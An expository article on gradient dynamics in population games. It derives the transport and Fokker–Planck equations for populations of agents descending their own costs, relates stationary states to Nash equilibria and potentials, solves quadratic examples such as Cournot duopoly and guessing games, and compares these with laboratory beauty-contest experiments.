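# Gradient dynamics in population games: when agents who descend their own costs reach a Nash equilibrium

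## The model: how individual descent becomes an equation for the whole population

A population game is a model of strategic interaction among so many people that no one person can noticeably affect the rest. *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) introduces the idea with commuters who choose a route to work. Each driver's delay depends on their own route and on how many others take each road, but not on who those others are, which is why population games are also commonly called anonymous games.

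Game theorists usually analyse such a situation by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody could do better by changing only their own action. Every population game with finitely many actions and continuous payoffs has at least one. But the general proof uses a fixed-point theorem and doesn't show how people would reach an equilibrium. Sandholm also doubts that players understand the whole game and correctly anticipate one another, especially when there are many of them. The alternative is to start the population out of equilibrium, specify how people adjust, and work out where they end up.

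Gradient dynamics is one such rule, for games in which an action is a continuous quantity such as a price or a departure time. Each agent shifts its action a little at a time in the direction that lowers its own cost fastest. As the agents move, the distribution of actions changes, which changes every agent's costs and therefore its best direction. This process may settle at a Nash equilibrium quickly, slowly or not at all, depending on the game.

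### Actions, densities and costs

Write x for an agent's action, a point on a line or in a higher-dimensional space, and m for the population density: the integral of m over a region is the fraction of agents whose actions lie there. The cost to an agent of using x while the population is at m is Φ(x,m). (Economists mostly write payoffs and maximise them; a cost is just a payoff with the sign flipped.)

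Many such games are built from a two-player game. If a player of x incurs cost c(x,y) against an opponent who plays y, then in the population version the player's cost is the average over everyone present, Φ(x,m) = ∫ c(x,y) m(y) dy. Friedman and Ostrov (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics over Continuous Action Spaces for Population Games*, build their games this way and picture the graph of Φ(x,m) against x, for the current m, as a landscape. When everyone plays the same y, the landscape is the curve c(·,y). Otherwise it is an average of such curves weighted by the density m, so it changes shape as players change their actions.

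For a concrete case, let the commuters choose when to leave instead of which road to take. Suppose everyone would ideally leave at eight, leaving h hours away from eight costs ½h², and traffic adds a delay equal to the density of people leaving at the same moment. Then

Φ(x,m) = ½(x − 8)² + m(x).

### What counts as an equilibrium

A density m is a mean-field Nash equilibrium if there is a constant K such that

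Φ(x,m) = K for every x in the support of m, and Φ(x,m) ≥ K for every other x.

The support is the set of actions in use. At equilibrium, all of these actions have the same cost, and no unused action has a lower one. The density inside Φ stays fixed in this comparison because one agent among infinitely many doesn't change it by moving. *A Nash equilibrium macroscopic closure for kinetic models coupled with Mean-Field Games* (Degond, Liu and Ringhofer, 2012) also gives an equivalent condition, that m is an equilibrium when ∫ Φ(x,m) m(x) dx ≤ ∫ Φ(x,m) m'(x) dx for every other density m'. The left side is the average of Φ(x,m) under m, and the right side is its average under m'. The inequality can hold for every m' only if m puts all its weight where Φ(x,m) is lowest.

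At the commuters' equilibrium, m(x) = K − ½(x − 8)² on the support. The total must be one, so K ≈ 0.655 and people leave between about 6:51 and 9:09. Leaving at 8:00 has a cost of 0.655, all from traffic, while leaving at 6:51 has the same cost, all from inconvenience, because the road is empty. Leaving at 6:30 would have a cost of 1.125.

### From N agents to one equation

Number the agents 1 to N, and let mᴺ be their empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/N on each agent's action. Every agent obeys

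dxᵢ/dt = −∇Φ(xᵢ, mᴺ).

The gradient is with respect to the first argument only, so an agent moves down the current landscape without accounting for how it will change. This is myopically optimal if the adjustment cost is quadratic in speed. An agent needs little information to follow this rule. As Friedman and Ostrov point out, a firm needs to know its own price and profit and have some idea of what it would earn at a slightly different price. It need not know its rivals' prices, or even who its rivals are.

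To get an equation for the density, take any smooth function ψ(x) that vanishes outside a bounded region, and follow its average over the population. Mathematicians call ψ a test function; it plays the part of a measuring instrument, and a density is fully determined once the average of every such ψ is known. By the chain rule,

d/dt (1/N) Σ ψ(xᵢ) = (1/N) Σ ∇ψ(xᵢ)·dxᵢ/dt = −(1/N) Σ ∇ψ(xᵢ)·∇Φ(xᵢ, mᴺ).

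So far this is exact for any N. Now let N grow, and suppose that mᴺ approaches a density m and that the costs converge along with it. Sums become integrals:

d/dt ∫ ψ m dx = −∫ ∇ψ·(m∇Φ) dx = ∫ ψ ∇·(m∇Φ) dx.

The last step is integration by parts, and it has no boundary term because ψ vanishes far out. Since the equality holds for every ψ, the factors multiplying ψ must agree:

∂m/∂t = ∇·(m∇Φ).

This is the continuity equation, or transport equation, with velocity −∇Φ. In one dimension, the fraction of agents below a point x changes only when agents cross x, because agents move continuously and none are added or removed. They cross at a rate equal to their speed times their density at x.

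The equation also describes how the density changes around a single agent as it moves. The right-hand side expands to ∇m·∇Φ + mΔΦ. The agent's motion cancels the first term, so the density in its immediate neighbourhood changes at the rate mΔΦ. Agents therefore bunch together in valleys of the landscape, where ΔΦ is positive, and spread apart on ridges, where it is negative.

Degond and colleagues explicitly assume that both the empirical distribution and the costs have limits as the number of agents goes to infinity. This assumption is mild for costs averaged over pairs of players, since an agent's effect on its own cost is a single term of size 1/N. The commuters' cost needs more care because it depends on the density at a point, and a finite set of agents has no density. For this cost, one first measures crowding over a small window and then shrinks the window. The velocity also needs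 a separate rule at the ends of a bounded interval, where Friedman and Ostrov set it to zero whenever it would carry agents out. They also warn that no existence and uniqueness theorem can cover every case, because the velocity can depend on the population in so many ways.

### Adding noise

Real agents make mistakes. They misjudge the slope, or the environment jostles them. The standard way to include this is to add an independent Brownian motion Wᵢ (a continuous random walk) to each agent's movement:

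dxᵢ = −∇Φ(xᵢ, mᴺ) dt + √(2σ) dWᵢ.

Here σ measures the strength of the noise. Repeat the test-function calculation using Itô's formula, the chain rule for Brownian motion, and two new terms turn up in the average of ψ. One is σ times the average of Δψ. The other is purely random, with a variance proportional to 1/N, so it dies out as the population grows: individual errors cancel, and their spreading effect remains. After two integrations by parts the density satisfies the Fokker–Planck equation

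∂m/∂t = ∇·(m∇Φ) + σΔm.

Since ∇m = m∇ln m, the noise term fits inside the transport term:

∂m/∂t = ∇·( m ∇[Φ + σ ln m] ).

The bracket, Φ + σ ln m, is the effective cost. The density evolves exactly as if agents descended this cost, rather than Φ, without noise. The term σ ln m raises the effective cost of crowded actions, even though no agent dislikes crowds. It reflects the fact that random motion carries more agents out of dense regions than into them, because dense regions have more agents to begin with.

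At rest the effective cost must be constant. To see why, call it μ and use μ itself as the test function: if m does not change, then 0 = −∫ m|∇μ|² dx, so μ has zero slope wherever there are agents, and noise puts agents everywhere. Rearranging Φ + σ ln m = K gives

m(x) = exp(−Φ(x,m)/σ) / Z,

where Z makes the total equal to one. This is a fixed-point condition and not a formula, since m appears on both sides, and it can have several solutions. Degond and colleagues prove, for a compact and connected set of actions, that its solutions are precisely the Nash equilibria of the game whose cost is μ. Their argument in the harder direction is short: an unused action would have effective cost minus infinity, so no equilibrium can leave any action unused.

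That theorem concerns the effective cost, and the same density is generally not a Nash equilibrium for the true cost Φ. If one action has a tenth of the density of another, the agents using it have a true cost that is higher by σ ln 10, or about 2.3σ. The discrepancy is small when the noise is small. Economists use a closely related formula, the logit choice rule, for games with finitely many actions. Its fixed points are called quantal response equilibria in the experimental literature.

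### Stationary, locally optimal, optimal

Without noise, if the density m is stationary, the landscape Φ(·,m) is also fixed and can serve as the test function. This gives 0 = −∫ m|∇Φ|² dx, so every agent sits at a point of zero slope. On a bounded set, an agent may also be pressed against the edge, with downhill pointing outward. Agents therefore cannot keep circulating in a way that leaves the density unchanged.

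An action at which an agent's cost has zero slope can be a global minimum of that cost, but it can also be a local maximum or a local minimum that is not global. In a local Nash equilibrium, no agent can lower its cost by a small change of action, which rules out strict local maxima. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can lower its cost by any change of action, which also rules out local minima that are not global. Every Nash equilibrium is a local Nash equilibrium, and every local Nash equilibrium is stationary, but the converses do not hold in general.

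The simplest example is a degenerate game in which other people do not matter at all. Let x range over the whole line and let

Φ(x) = x⁴/4 + x³/3 − x², so that Φ'(x) = x(x − 1)(x + 2).

The slope is zero at three points: a deep valley at −2 with cost −8/3, a hilltop at 0 with cost 0, and a shallow valley at 1 with cost −5/12.

| Where the agents sit | Stationary state | Local Nash equilibrium | Mean-field Nash equilibrium |
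|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | yes | no | no |
| All at 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Half at −2, half at 1 | yes | yes | no |
| All at −2 | yes | yes | yes |

If the population starts evenly spread between −1 and 1, everyone to the left of 0 moves to −2 and everyone to the right moves to 1, and they stay there. The half at 1 has a cost of −5/12. The cost at −2 is lower, at −8/3, but these agents would have to increase their cost first to get there. Any other split of the population between −2 and 1 is also stationary, so this game has one Nash equilibrium and a continuum of local ones.

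If the landscape is convex in the agent's own action x for every m, any action where the slope is zero minimizes the agent's cost over all actions. Without convexity, even a stable resting state need not be a Nash equilibrium, so convexity is the first thing to check in any particular game.

With noise, the same game has a single stationary density, proportional to exp(−Φ/σ). The valleys differ in depth by 9/4, so at σ = ½ the density at −2 is exp(4.5), or about 90, times the density at 1. As σ shrinks, nearly all agents end up near −2, in the deeper valley. But an agent in the shallow valley has to climb 5/12 by chance before it can cross, and the typical wait grows like exp(5/(12σ)), so weaker noise also makes the population take much longer to settle. *Equilibrium selection via Optimal transport* (2017) uses the same density ratio to rank the Nash equilibria of a finite-player game with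 a potential, and counts those with higher stationary density under noise as more stable.

### Games with a potential

In some games, all these separate descents add up to the descent of a single function U of the density m, called a potential. Its derivative is the cost, δU/δm = Φ, so moving a small mass s of agents from action x to action y changes U by s[Φ(y,m) − Φ(x,m)], up to terms of order s².

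Only differences in cost enter that definition, which Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, makes the basis of the theory for finitely many actions. Adding to everyone's cost an amount that depends on the population but not on the agent's own action leaves all incentives alone, and it leaves the potential alone as well. What a game needs is a symmetry between externalities. Extra agents at y must affect the cost of x, relative to other actions, in the same way that extra agents at x affect the cost of y. A cost made of a private part V(x) and an average over pairs c(x,y) with c(x,y) = c(y,x) passes the test, with

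U(m) = ∫ V m dx + ½ ∬ c(x,y) m(x) m(y) dx dy.

The commuters have a potential too, namely ∫ ½(x − 8)² m dx + ½ ∫ m² dx.

Now differentiate U along the dynamics without noise. By the definition of U and the chain rule, then the transport equation, then the product rule for a divergence,

dU/dt = ∫ Φ ∂m/∂t dx

= ∫ Φ ∇·(m∇Φ) dx

= ∫ ∇·(Φ m∇Φ) dx − ∫ ∇Φ·(m∇Φ) dx

= −∫ m|∇Φ|² dx.

The first integral on the third line is the total flux through the boundary, which vanishes because no agents cross it. The remaining term is never positive, and the potential falls as long as a positive fraction of the population has a nonzero cost gradient.

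With noise, the free energy U + σ ∫ m ln m dx replaces U. Its derivative with respect to m is the effective cost μ, up to an additive constant, and the same four-line calculation shows that the free energy changes at the rate −∫ m|∇μ|² dx.

The potential can fall even as people become worse off on average. An agent's cost changes because of its own movement and everyone else's. Its own movement lowers its cost at the rate |∇Φ|², and dU/dt is minus the population average of that rate, so it leaves out the effect of other people's movements. In the formula for U above, the interaction term carries a factor ½, whereas in the average cost it counts in full. The commuters' average cost is lowest, at about 0.624, when departures spread over a wider interval, from about 6:34 to 9:26. If they start there and each descends their own cost, they end at the equilibrium, where everyone's cost is 0.655.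 The potential has fallen, but the average cost has risen by 5 per cent. Sandholm describes the classical remedy of charging each agent for the marginal harm done to others, which makes the average cost of the original game the potential of the new one.

### Steepest descent, measured by how far people move

Mathematicians describe the transport equation in a potential game as the gradient flow of U in Wasserstein distance, meaning that the density follows the steepest descent of U. Which direction is steepest depends on how the size of a step is measured, and there is more than one sensible way to measure it for densities.

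The Wasserstein distance W2 between two populations is the smallest root-mean-square distance between partners that can be achieved by matching each agent of one population with an agent of the other. If one population is concentrated very close to 0 and another very close to 0.01, they are about 0.01 apart. Comparing the heights of their densities at each point would instead make them as different as any two populations can be, because they do not overlap. Under that measure, the steepest way to lower U would be to remove agents from high-cost actions and make them reappear at low-cost ones, however distant.

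To see that this measure produces the right dynamics, take a short time step τ and let the population choose its next density m' by minimising

U(m') + W2(m,m')² / (2τ).

Each step minimises the potential U plus a penalty on the distance agents travel. Suppose the agent at x moves by a small amount h(x). To first order, U changes by ∫ ∇Φ·h m dx, and the penalty is ∫ |h|² m dx / (2τ). The sum splits into a separate problem for each agent, which is to minimise ∇Φ·h + |h|²/(2τ). The solution is h = −τ∇Φ, a small step down the agent's own cost. The single minimisation for the whole population is therefore the same calculation as many separate selfish ones. *Optimal transport and Cournot-Nash equilibria* (2012) starts from a function whose minimisers are equilibria, proposes this step-by-step scheme to find them, and notes that the continuous limit amounts to each agent following the gradient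 of its own cost.

The identity for dU/dt means that U falls at a rate equal to the population average of |∇Φ|², just as a ball rolling through treacle loses height at a rate equal to the squared slope.

### What a falling potential does not settle

The population still may not reach an equilibrium. If Φ(x) = −x on the whole line, every agent moves right forever and U falls without limit. If Φ(x) = e^(−x), U is bounded below, but the agents still move right forever because Φ has no minimum. Noise alone can also prevent the population from settling. On an unbounded line with a flat cost, the population keeps diffusing outward and the free energy keeps falling.

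When U is bounded below, integrating the identity over time shows that the dissipation ∫ m|∇Φ|² dx, which is the squared slope averaged over agents, has a finite time integral. It therefore tends to zero along some sequence of times going to infinity. Proving that the density itself converges also requires that the population stays within bounds and that there are not too many resting states. A convergence rate requires the dissipation to be large whenever U is far above its minimum. For instance, if the dissipation is always at least 2λ times the excess of U over its minimum, then that excess decays at least as fast as exp(−2λt).

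Then there may be several critical points, and "critical" can have two meanings. In the first, moving a few agents to any other positions does not lower U to first order. This means ∫ Φ(x,m)(m' − m) dx ≥ 0 for every m', which is again the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In the second, shifting agents slightly from where they are does not lower U to first order. This means the slopes are zero, so the state is stationary but not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. Gradient dynamics moves agents only through small shifts. In the game with two valleys, the dynamics without noise therefore stays at the half-and-half split, even though the potential there is −37/24, well above the minimum of −8/3.

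A state that passes the stronger test may also fail to be a minimum of U. Sandholm gives a coordination game with three actions and seven Nash equilibria, of which only three are local optima of the potential. The other four satisfy the first-order conditions but are unstable under a large class of adjustment rules. If U is convex under mixing of densities, every Nash equilibrium is a global minimum. For the noisy dynamics, Degond and colleagues similarly distinguish global minima of the free energy, which are the most stable equilibria, from equilibria that are unstable or only locally stable. They add that when several stable equilibria coexist, a population can change suddenly as a parameter varies, and its state can depend on its history.

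### Names and origins

The model has several names, of which "best-reply strategy" is misleading. Economists following Friedman and Ostrov call it gradient dynamics. The published version of *Large-Scale Dynamics of Mean-Field Games Driven by Local Nash Equilibria* (Degond, Liu and Ringhofer, 2013) calls it the "best-reply strategy" because each agent lowers its cost assuming that the others will stay put. In the paper's example, a worker invests in training in whatever direction raises her wage fastest, treating the rest of her team as fixed.

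Gradient dynamics differ from the best-response dynamic of evolutionary game theory, in which, as Sandholm defines it, agents occasionally get to revise their action and switch straight to a currently optimal one. In the game with two valleys, agents at 1 who revise at unit rate under the best-response dynamic jump to −2, so only a fraction e^(−t) of them remain at 1 after time t, whereas under gradient dynamics they all remain. The stationary states of the best-response dynamic are exactly the Nash equilibria, but the dynamic requires agents to be able to find the lowest point of the entire cost landscape.

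The noisy version is also called mean-field Langevin dynamics, after the Langevin equation in physics, which describes a particle pushed downhill and shaken at random. Degond and colleagues use "mean-field game" for any game with a continuum of players, but the term more often means a dynamic game in which agents plan their whole future path. From here on, it has this second meaning.

Degond and colleagues trace games with a continuum of players to Aumann in 1964, Schmeidler in 1973 and Mas-Colell in 1984, among others. Friedman and Ostrov cite Simon, and Arrow and Hurwicz, for the earlier use of gradient adjustment in games with a fixed number of players. Work on status spending combined the two ideas. *Landscape Dynamics and Conspicuous Consumption* (Friedman and Abraham, 2004) had players climbing a landscape that shifts as they climb, and derived a partial differential equation for the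 distribution. *Conspicuous Consumption Dynamics* (Friedman and Ostrov, 2007) developed the application further. *Gradient dynamics in population games* (Friedman and Ostrov, 2010) gave a general treatment, with conditions under which gradient adjustment is myopically optimal, and used a local form of Nash equilibrium to characterise the steady states in one broad class of games. In 2012, Degond, Liu and Ringhofer added the noise and the free energy, drawing on kinetic theory, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules.

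## Guessing the average and competing in output: quadratic games solved exactly

Most population games have no formula for the density at a later time. An exception is the family in which an agent's velocity is linear in its own action and in the population's average action:

v(x,m) = a + bx + cM, where M = ∫ x m(x) dx.

The corresponding cost is Φ(x,m) = −ax − ½bx² − cMx, plus any term that doesn't involve x. When b is negative, the cost is bowl-shaped in x, with curvature |b|. The constant c describes how other people's actions tilt the bowl. A higher average makes higher actions more attractive if c is positive and less attractive if c is negative.

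### The solution

Averaging the velocity over the population gives an equation for the mean that involves nothing else:

dM/dt = a + (b + c)M.

If b + c is not zero, the mean has a resting point M* = −a/(b + c), and

M(t) − M* = (M(0) − M*) e^{(b+c)t}.

Now subtract the equation for the mean from the equation for one agent. The terms in a and c cancel, which leaves

d(x − M)/dt = b(x − M), so x(t) − M(t) = (x(0) − M(0)) e^{bt}.

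Every agent's distance from the mean changes by the same factor. The density therefore keeps its shape while it slides along the line and shrinks or stretches. If it starts as m₀, then

m(t,x) = e^{−bt} m₀( M(0) + (x − M(t)) e^{−bt} ).

Friedman and Ostrov prove that this is the only solution when m₀ has bounded support. They first solve for the mean, which turns the landscape into a known function of time, and then follow each agent's path across it. Their formula divides by b + c, so the case b + c = 0 is separate, and there the mean moves at constant speed, with M(t) = M(0) + at. The method also extends to costs with higher powers of the opponent's action, if the agent's own action appears only up to its square. One then solves a finite set of equations for the mean, the mean square and so on, usually numerically.

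Every game in the family has a potential. With V for the variance of m, it is

U(m) = −aM − ½(b + c)M² − ½bV.

The mean and the variance enter separately, and so they evolve separately.

### Firms choosing output

Two firms choose outputs x and y, the price is 1 − x − y, and each unit costs 0.1 to make. This is the duopoly that Cournot analysed in 1838. A firm's profit is x(0.9 − x − y), so in the population version

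Φ(x,m) = −x(0.9 − x − M) and v = 0.9 − 2x − M.

Here a = 0.9, b = −2 and c = −1, so the equilibrium output is 0.9/3 = 0.3. If the mean starts at 0.5, its distance from equilibrium is multiplied by e^{−3} per unit of time, and at t = 1 the mean is about 0.31. Firms that started evenly spread between 0 and 1 now lie between about 0.24 and 0.38. Outputs must stay between 0 and 1, but the velocity points inward at both ends, so the formula for the whole line still applies.

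It is less clear what a population of duopolists represents. Friedman and Ostrov offer three interpretations but call none of them compelling. In the first, a firm faces a large pool of potential rivals. In the second, it sells many products, each against a different rival. In the third, the density represents the management's shifting beliefs about one rival.

If the firms jumped to their best reply to the current average, (0.9 − M)/2, instead of moving gradually, the mean would go from 0.5 to 0.2, then 0.35, then 0.275, overshooting the equilibrium each time. When b is negative, each jump multiplies the mean's deviation from equilibrium by c/|b|, so the jumps converge only if c lies between −|b| and |b|. Gradient dynamics requires only c < |b|. Under it, the firms don't overshoot however strongly they react against one another, because their cost gradients adjust continuously as the average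 moves.

### Aiming at a multiple of the average

Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. In the usual generalisation each player names a number and aims at k times the average of all the numbers. With a quadratic penalty for missing,

Φ(x,m) = ½(x − kM)² and v = kM − x,

so a = 0, b = −1 and c = k. In a Nash equilibrium everyone must sit at kM. Then everyone sits at the same number, which is also the mean, so M = kM. Unless k = 1, the only solution is 0.

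With k = 2/3, the guesses approach one another much faster than they approach the equilibrium, because distances from the mean decay as e^{−t} while the mean decays as e^{−t/3}. If the guesses start spread from 0 to 100 with an average of 50, then by t = 3 they cover a range of only 5, but their average is still 18.4.

When k = 1, any number is an equilibrium if everyone guesses it. The mean guess stays constant, and the guesses converge to their initial mean.

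With k = 1.5 the mean grows as e^{t/2}, and the guesses run off to plus or minus infinity unless their average is exactly 0 at the start. Yet "everyone at 0" is a Nash equilibrium, the only one, and the landscape is a bowl for every m. Convexity in one's own action guarantees that a resting population is at a Nash equilibrium, but not that a moving population comes to rest. The potential makes the difference visible. For this game it is

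U(m) = ½V + ½(1 − k)M².

When k = 1.5, a population concentrated at z has U = −z²/4, so U has no lower bound. The equilibrium at 0 is a saddle, because U rises if the guesses spread out around 0 and falls if they all shift together. No single player gains by leaving 0, but once the average is slightly positive, the target is above the average, and every player moves toward it, which pushes the average further from 0.

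### Two kinds of monotonicity

Mathematicians use two conditions on the cost to rule out this sort of behaviour, and neither requires a potential. A cost is Lasry–Lions monotone if, for any two densities m and m',

∫ [Φ(x,m) − Φ(x,m')] (m − m')(dx) ≥ 0.

If m' is the population before a change and m the population after it, then m − m' is positive where agents have arrived and negative where they have left. The condition then means that crowding raises costs, in the sense that they go up more on average where agents arrived than where they left. In the quadratic family, Φ(x,m) − Φ(x,m') = −c(M − M')x, up to a term without x that integrates to zero. The integral is therefore −c(M − M')², which is nonnegative for all m and m' exactly when c ≤ 0.

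For displacement monotonicity, pair each agent x of one population with an agent x' of the other, in any way at all. The condition is that the average of

(x − x')·[∇Φ(x,m) − ∇Φ(x',m')]

is at least zero for every such pairing. Write D = x − x' for the gap between partners. In the quadratic family the average works out as

−b·(variance of D) − (b + c)·(mean of D)².

If one population is a shifted copy of the other, we can pair their agents so that D has zero variance. If the two populations have equal means, D has mean zero. So the condition holds for all pairings exactly when b ≤ 0 and b + c ≤ 0.

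The dynamics explain why these are the two exponents in the explicit solution. If both populations follow gradient dynamics and their members keep the same partners, half the average squared gap between partners changes at a rate of minus the quantity above. Under displacement monotonicity, therefore, the average squared gap never grows, and neither does the Wasserstein distance between the two populations. If b and b + c are both negative, this distance shrinks at least as fast as e^{−λt}, where λ is the smaller of |b| and |b + c|. *Particle System Approximation of Nash Equilibria in Large Games* (Tangpi and Touzi, 2025) proves a contraction of this kind for a much wider class of costs.

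| Game | b | c | Lasry–Lions monotone | Displacement monotone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot | −2 | −1 | yes | yes | converges to 0.3 |
| Guessing, k = 2/3 | −1 | 2/3 | no | yes | converges to 0 |
| Guessing, k = 1 | −1 | 1 | no | yes, but not strictly | settles at the initial mean |
| Guessing, k = 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | no | no | runs off to infinity |
| An outward-curving landscape | 1 | −2 | yes | no | mean settles, spread grows without limit |

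The contest with k = 2/3 converges even though it fails the Lasry–Lions condition. The cost of naming 1 is 25/18 if everyone else is at −1 but 1/18 if everyone else is at 1, so the action's cost falls when others take it too. The potential U explains why the dynamics still converge. It equals 1/6 when everyone is at −1 and when everyone is at 1. Mixing the two populations half and half raises it to 1/2, so U is not convex under mixing. But if everyone moves halfway from −1 to 1, they all meet at 0, where U is 0. U is displacement convex, meaning convex along such movements, and gradient dynamics also changes the population by moving agents. As Tangpi and Touzi note, a potential that is convex under mixing has a Lasry–Lions monotone cost, while a displacement convex potential has a displacement monotone one.

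The Lasry–Lions condition alone doesn't make gradient dynamics converge to a Nash equilibrium. A cost that ignores the population satisfies it trivially, but *Mean Field Games systems under displacement monotonicity* (2021) points out that such a cost is displacement monotone only if it is convex. The game with two valleys, for example, is Lasry–Lions monotone, but half its agents can stay in the wrong valley forever. If a Lasry–Lions monotone cost is also convex in the agent's own action, it is displacement monotone. In the quadratic family this is immediate, since b ≤ 0 and c ≤ 0 imply b + c ≤ 0.

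*Mean Field Games Master Equations with Non-separable Hamiltonians and Displacement Monotonicity* (2021) shows that one can also create displacement monotonicity by adding a large enough multiple of |x|² to any cost with bounded second derivatives, which leaves the Lasry–Lions condition unchanged. An example from growth theory in Friedman and Ostrov shows how large the quadratic term must be. Each person contributes x to a common project, earns xM, and bears a private cost a₁x + ½a₂x². The velocity is M − a₁ − a₂x, so c = 1 and the Lasry–Lions condition fails for every a₂. If x can be any real number, contributions converge when a₂ > 1 and diverge when a₂ < 1, in a direction that depends on the initial mean.

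### With noise

Random errors cancel in the average, so noise leaves the equation for the mean as it was. The variance obeys

dV/dt = 2bV + 2σ.

Noise adds variance at a constant rate, and when b is negative, the descent removes it in proportion to the current variance. The two rates balance at V = σ/|b|. If b + c is also negative, the limiting density is normal with mean M* and this variance. In the Cournot game with σ = 0.01, outputs end up around 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

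The interaction constant c affects where the bell curve is centred and whether it stays there, but not its limiting variance. In the guessing game with k = 1.5, a bell curve centred on 0 is stationary, but any displacement of its centre grows. With k = 1, the centre can be anywhere. An infinite population then keeps its initial mean, but in a group of N people the average wanders, gaining variance 2σ/N per unit of time, so a small group slowly drifts from one convention to another.

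### Guessing games in the laboratory

People have played the guessing game for money many times. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) seated groups of 15 to 18 people in a classroom and asked each person to write down a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to the target, k times the group's mean, won 20 marks (about $13). Tied winners shared the prize, and everyone else got nothing. Each group played four rounds, and after each round the players saw all the numbers, their mean and the target on a blackboard. k was 1/2 for 48 people, 2/3 for 67 and 4/3 for 51.

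With k = 2/3, the mean guesses in the four groups were:

| Group size | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 39.7 | 28.6 | 20.2 | 16.7 |
| 15 | 37.7 | 20.2 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 32.9 | 20.3 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| 18 | 36.4 | 26.5 | 16.7 | 8.7 |

With k = 1/2 the medians fell faster, from between 14 and 30 in the first round to 2 or less in the fourth. The means were more erratic, because a few people wrote very high numbers late in the game. In *Boundedly Rational Rule Learning in a Guessing Game*, Stahl (1996) suspects that these people cared more about annoying the others than about winning. *Individual evolutionary learning in repeated beauty contest games* (Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko, 2024) describes a longer session with k = 1/2, in which the median fell from 30 to 0.16 in ten rounds.

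With k = 4/3, the guesses rose, and by the fourth round 68 per cent of people chose 100. Everyone choosing 100 is an equilibrium because no higher guess is allowed. Everyone choosing 0 is also an equilibrium, but the groups moved away from it.

Friedman and Ostrov call such results broadly consistent with gradient dynamics. This is right for the average guess, which moves in the predicted direction on both sides of k = 1, and faster for k = 1/2 than for k = 2/3. The spread of guesses also shrinks, as predicted. But this is weak evidence for gradient dynamics, because step-by-step reasoning predicts much the same. The players also had almost no gradient to follow, since with a single prize for the closest guess, a small change in a losing number usually earns nothing.

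Individual guesses are more informative, and in the first round they favour step-by-step reasoning. Someone who expects the others to average 50 should choose 50k, someone who expects the others to choose 50k should choose 50k², and so on. Gradient dynamics takes the first guesses as given, while step-by-step reasoning predicts that they cluster near 50k and 50k². Nagel found that for k = 1/2 and k = 2/3, almost half the first guesses were close to one of these two numbers, and at most a tenth reflected three or more steps.

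Later rounds fit neither account well. A myopic player moves towards k times the previous mean and has no reason to go past it. But with k = 2/3, three of the four groups brought their mean down by more than a third per round on average, which is faster than if everyone had guessed exactly k times the previous mean. These players were anticipating the fall, which gradient dynamics rules out. They did not learn to reason more deeply, though, since the most common guess in rounds two to four stayed around k² times the previous mean.

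Nagel preferred a directional explanation. A player's multiplier is their guess divided by the previous round's mean, and players should lower it if it turned out too high and raise it if it turned out too low. Among players who had not just won, 73 per cent of changes fitted this rule, whereas 58 per cent would have fitted a rule that multipliers always fall. As in gradient adjustment, players correct themselves in the direction of their last error, but they adjust the multiplier rather than the guess. A player with a constant multiplier already expects the mean to keep falling.

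Stahl fitted the same data with a model in which players gradually switch to whichever number of reasoning steps would have done best so far. This model fitted far better than the rival learning models, and Stahl rejected the idea that each player sticks to one number of steps. So in these data, gradient adjustment describes the group fairly well but individual players poorly.

A game with two numbers distinguishes the theories better. In *Learning in Two-Dimensional Beauty Contest Games*, Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko (2019) had each player guess x and y, with targets that depended linearly on both averages. Groups of ten played fifteen rounds, and pay fell smoothly with distance from the targets, so everyone had a slope to follow. All four versions had an equilibrium at x = 90, y = 20. In one of them, raising the average y by 1 lowered its target by 1.5. If everyone in that version jumps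 to the previous round's target, an error in y grows because it is multiplied by −1.5 each round. With two steps of reasoning, the factor is 2.25, so the error grows faster. Under gradient dynamics with a quadratic penalty, the error decays at rate 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and the groups did converge.

When the coefficient is +1.5 instead, all these theories predict that y moves away from 20, and the observed y stayed near 100. In the remaining unstable version, x falls to 0 under gradient dynamics, and y should then settle at 38. The groups ended up with x at 0 and y near 38.

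This is much better evidence for gradual adjustment than the original game provides, but it again concerns averages. Anufriev and colleagues could explain their results with an adaptive model in which guesses move part of the way from the last average to the last target, which is gradient dynamics in discrete steps. But the same equation for the average describes a group in which some people repeat the last average and the rest jump all the way to the target, so we cannot tell from the average which is happening. In their later comparison, an evolutionary model fit more closely in all the two-number games and most of the one-number games. Its simulated players keep a pool of candidate guesses and favour those that would have paid well in the previous round, which requires knowing the payoffs of distant guesses as well as the local slope.

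## Choices on a bounded interval: stable states that are not Nash equilibria

Agents who see only the slope at their own action can settle far from the best action available. Friedman and Ostrov have a simple example, a game of repulsion on the interval from 0 to 1. An agent at x gains (x − y)² from an opponent at y, so everyone wants to be far from everyone else. A gain is a negative cost, and averaging over opponents gives

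Φ(x,m) = −(x − M)² − V and v = 2(x − M),

where M is the mean of m and V is its variance.

The cost is highest at the mean, so agents on either side move away from it. In the notation for quadratic games, b = 2 and c = −2. Until an agent reaches an end of the interval, the mean stays fixed because b + c = 0, and every agent's distance from it grows as e^{2t}. On the whole line the agents would separate forever, but here they stop at 0 and 1.

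Suppose 30 per cent of agents start at 0.45 and the rest at 0.55. By t = 1.5 the first group is at 0 and the second is at 1, and no agent moves after that. A smooth initial distribution also ends in a split, but the shares are harder to predict. Friedman and Ostrov simulate a population with initial density 2x, which has a mean of 2/3. The mean drifts as agents accumulate at the ends, and the final split is between agents who started below about 0.64 and those who started above it. The lower group, about 41 per cent of the population, finishes at 0.

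### Only the even split is a Nash equilibrium

Every split of the agents between the two ends is stationary, but in a Nash equilibrium every agent must be at the point of lowest cost, which is the end further from the mean. If the mean were below ½, every agent would have to be at 1, which would make the mean 1, a contradiction. A mean above ½ leads to a contradiction in the same way. So the mean is exactly ½, and half the agents are at each end.

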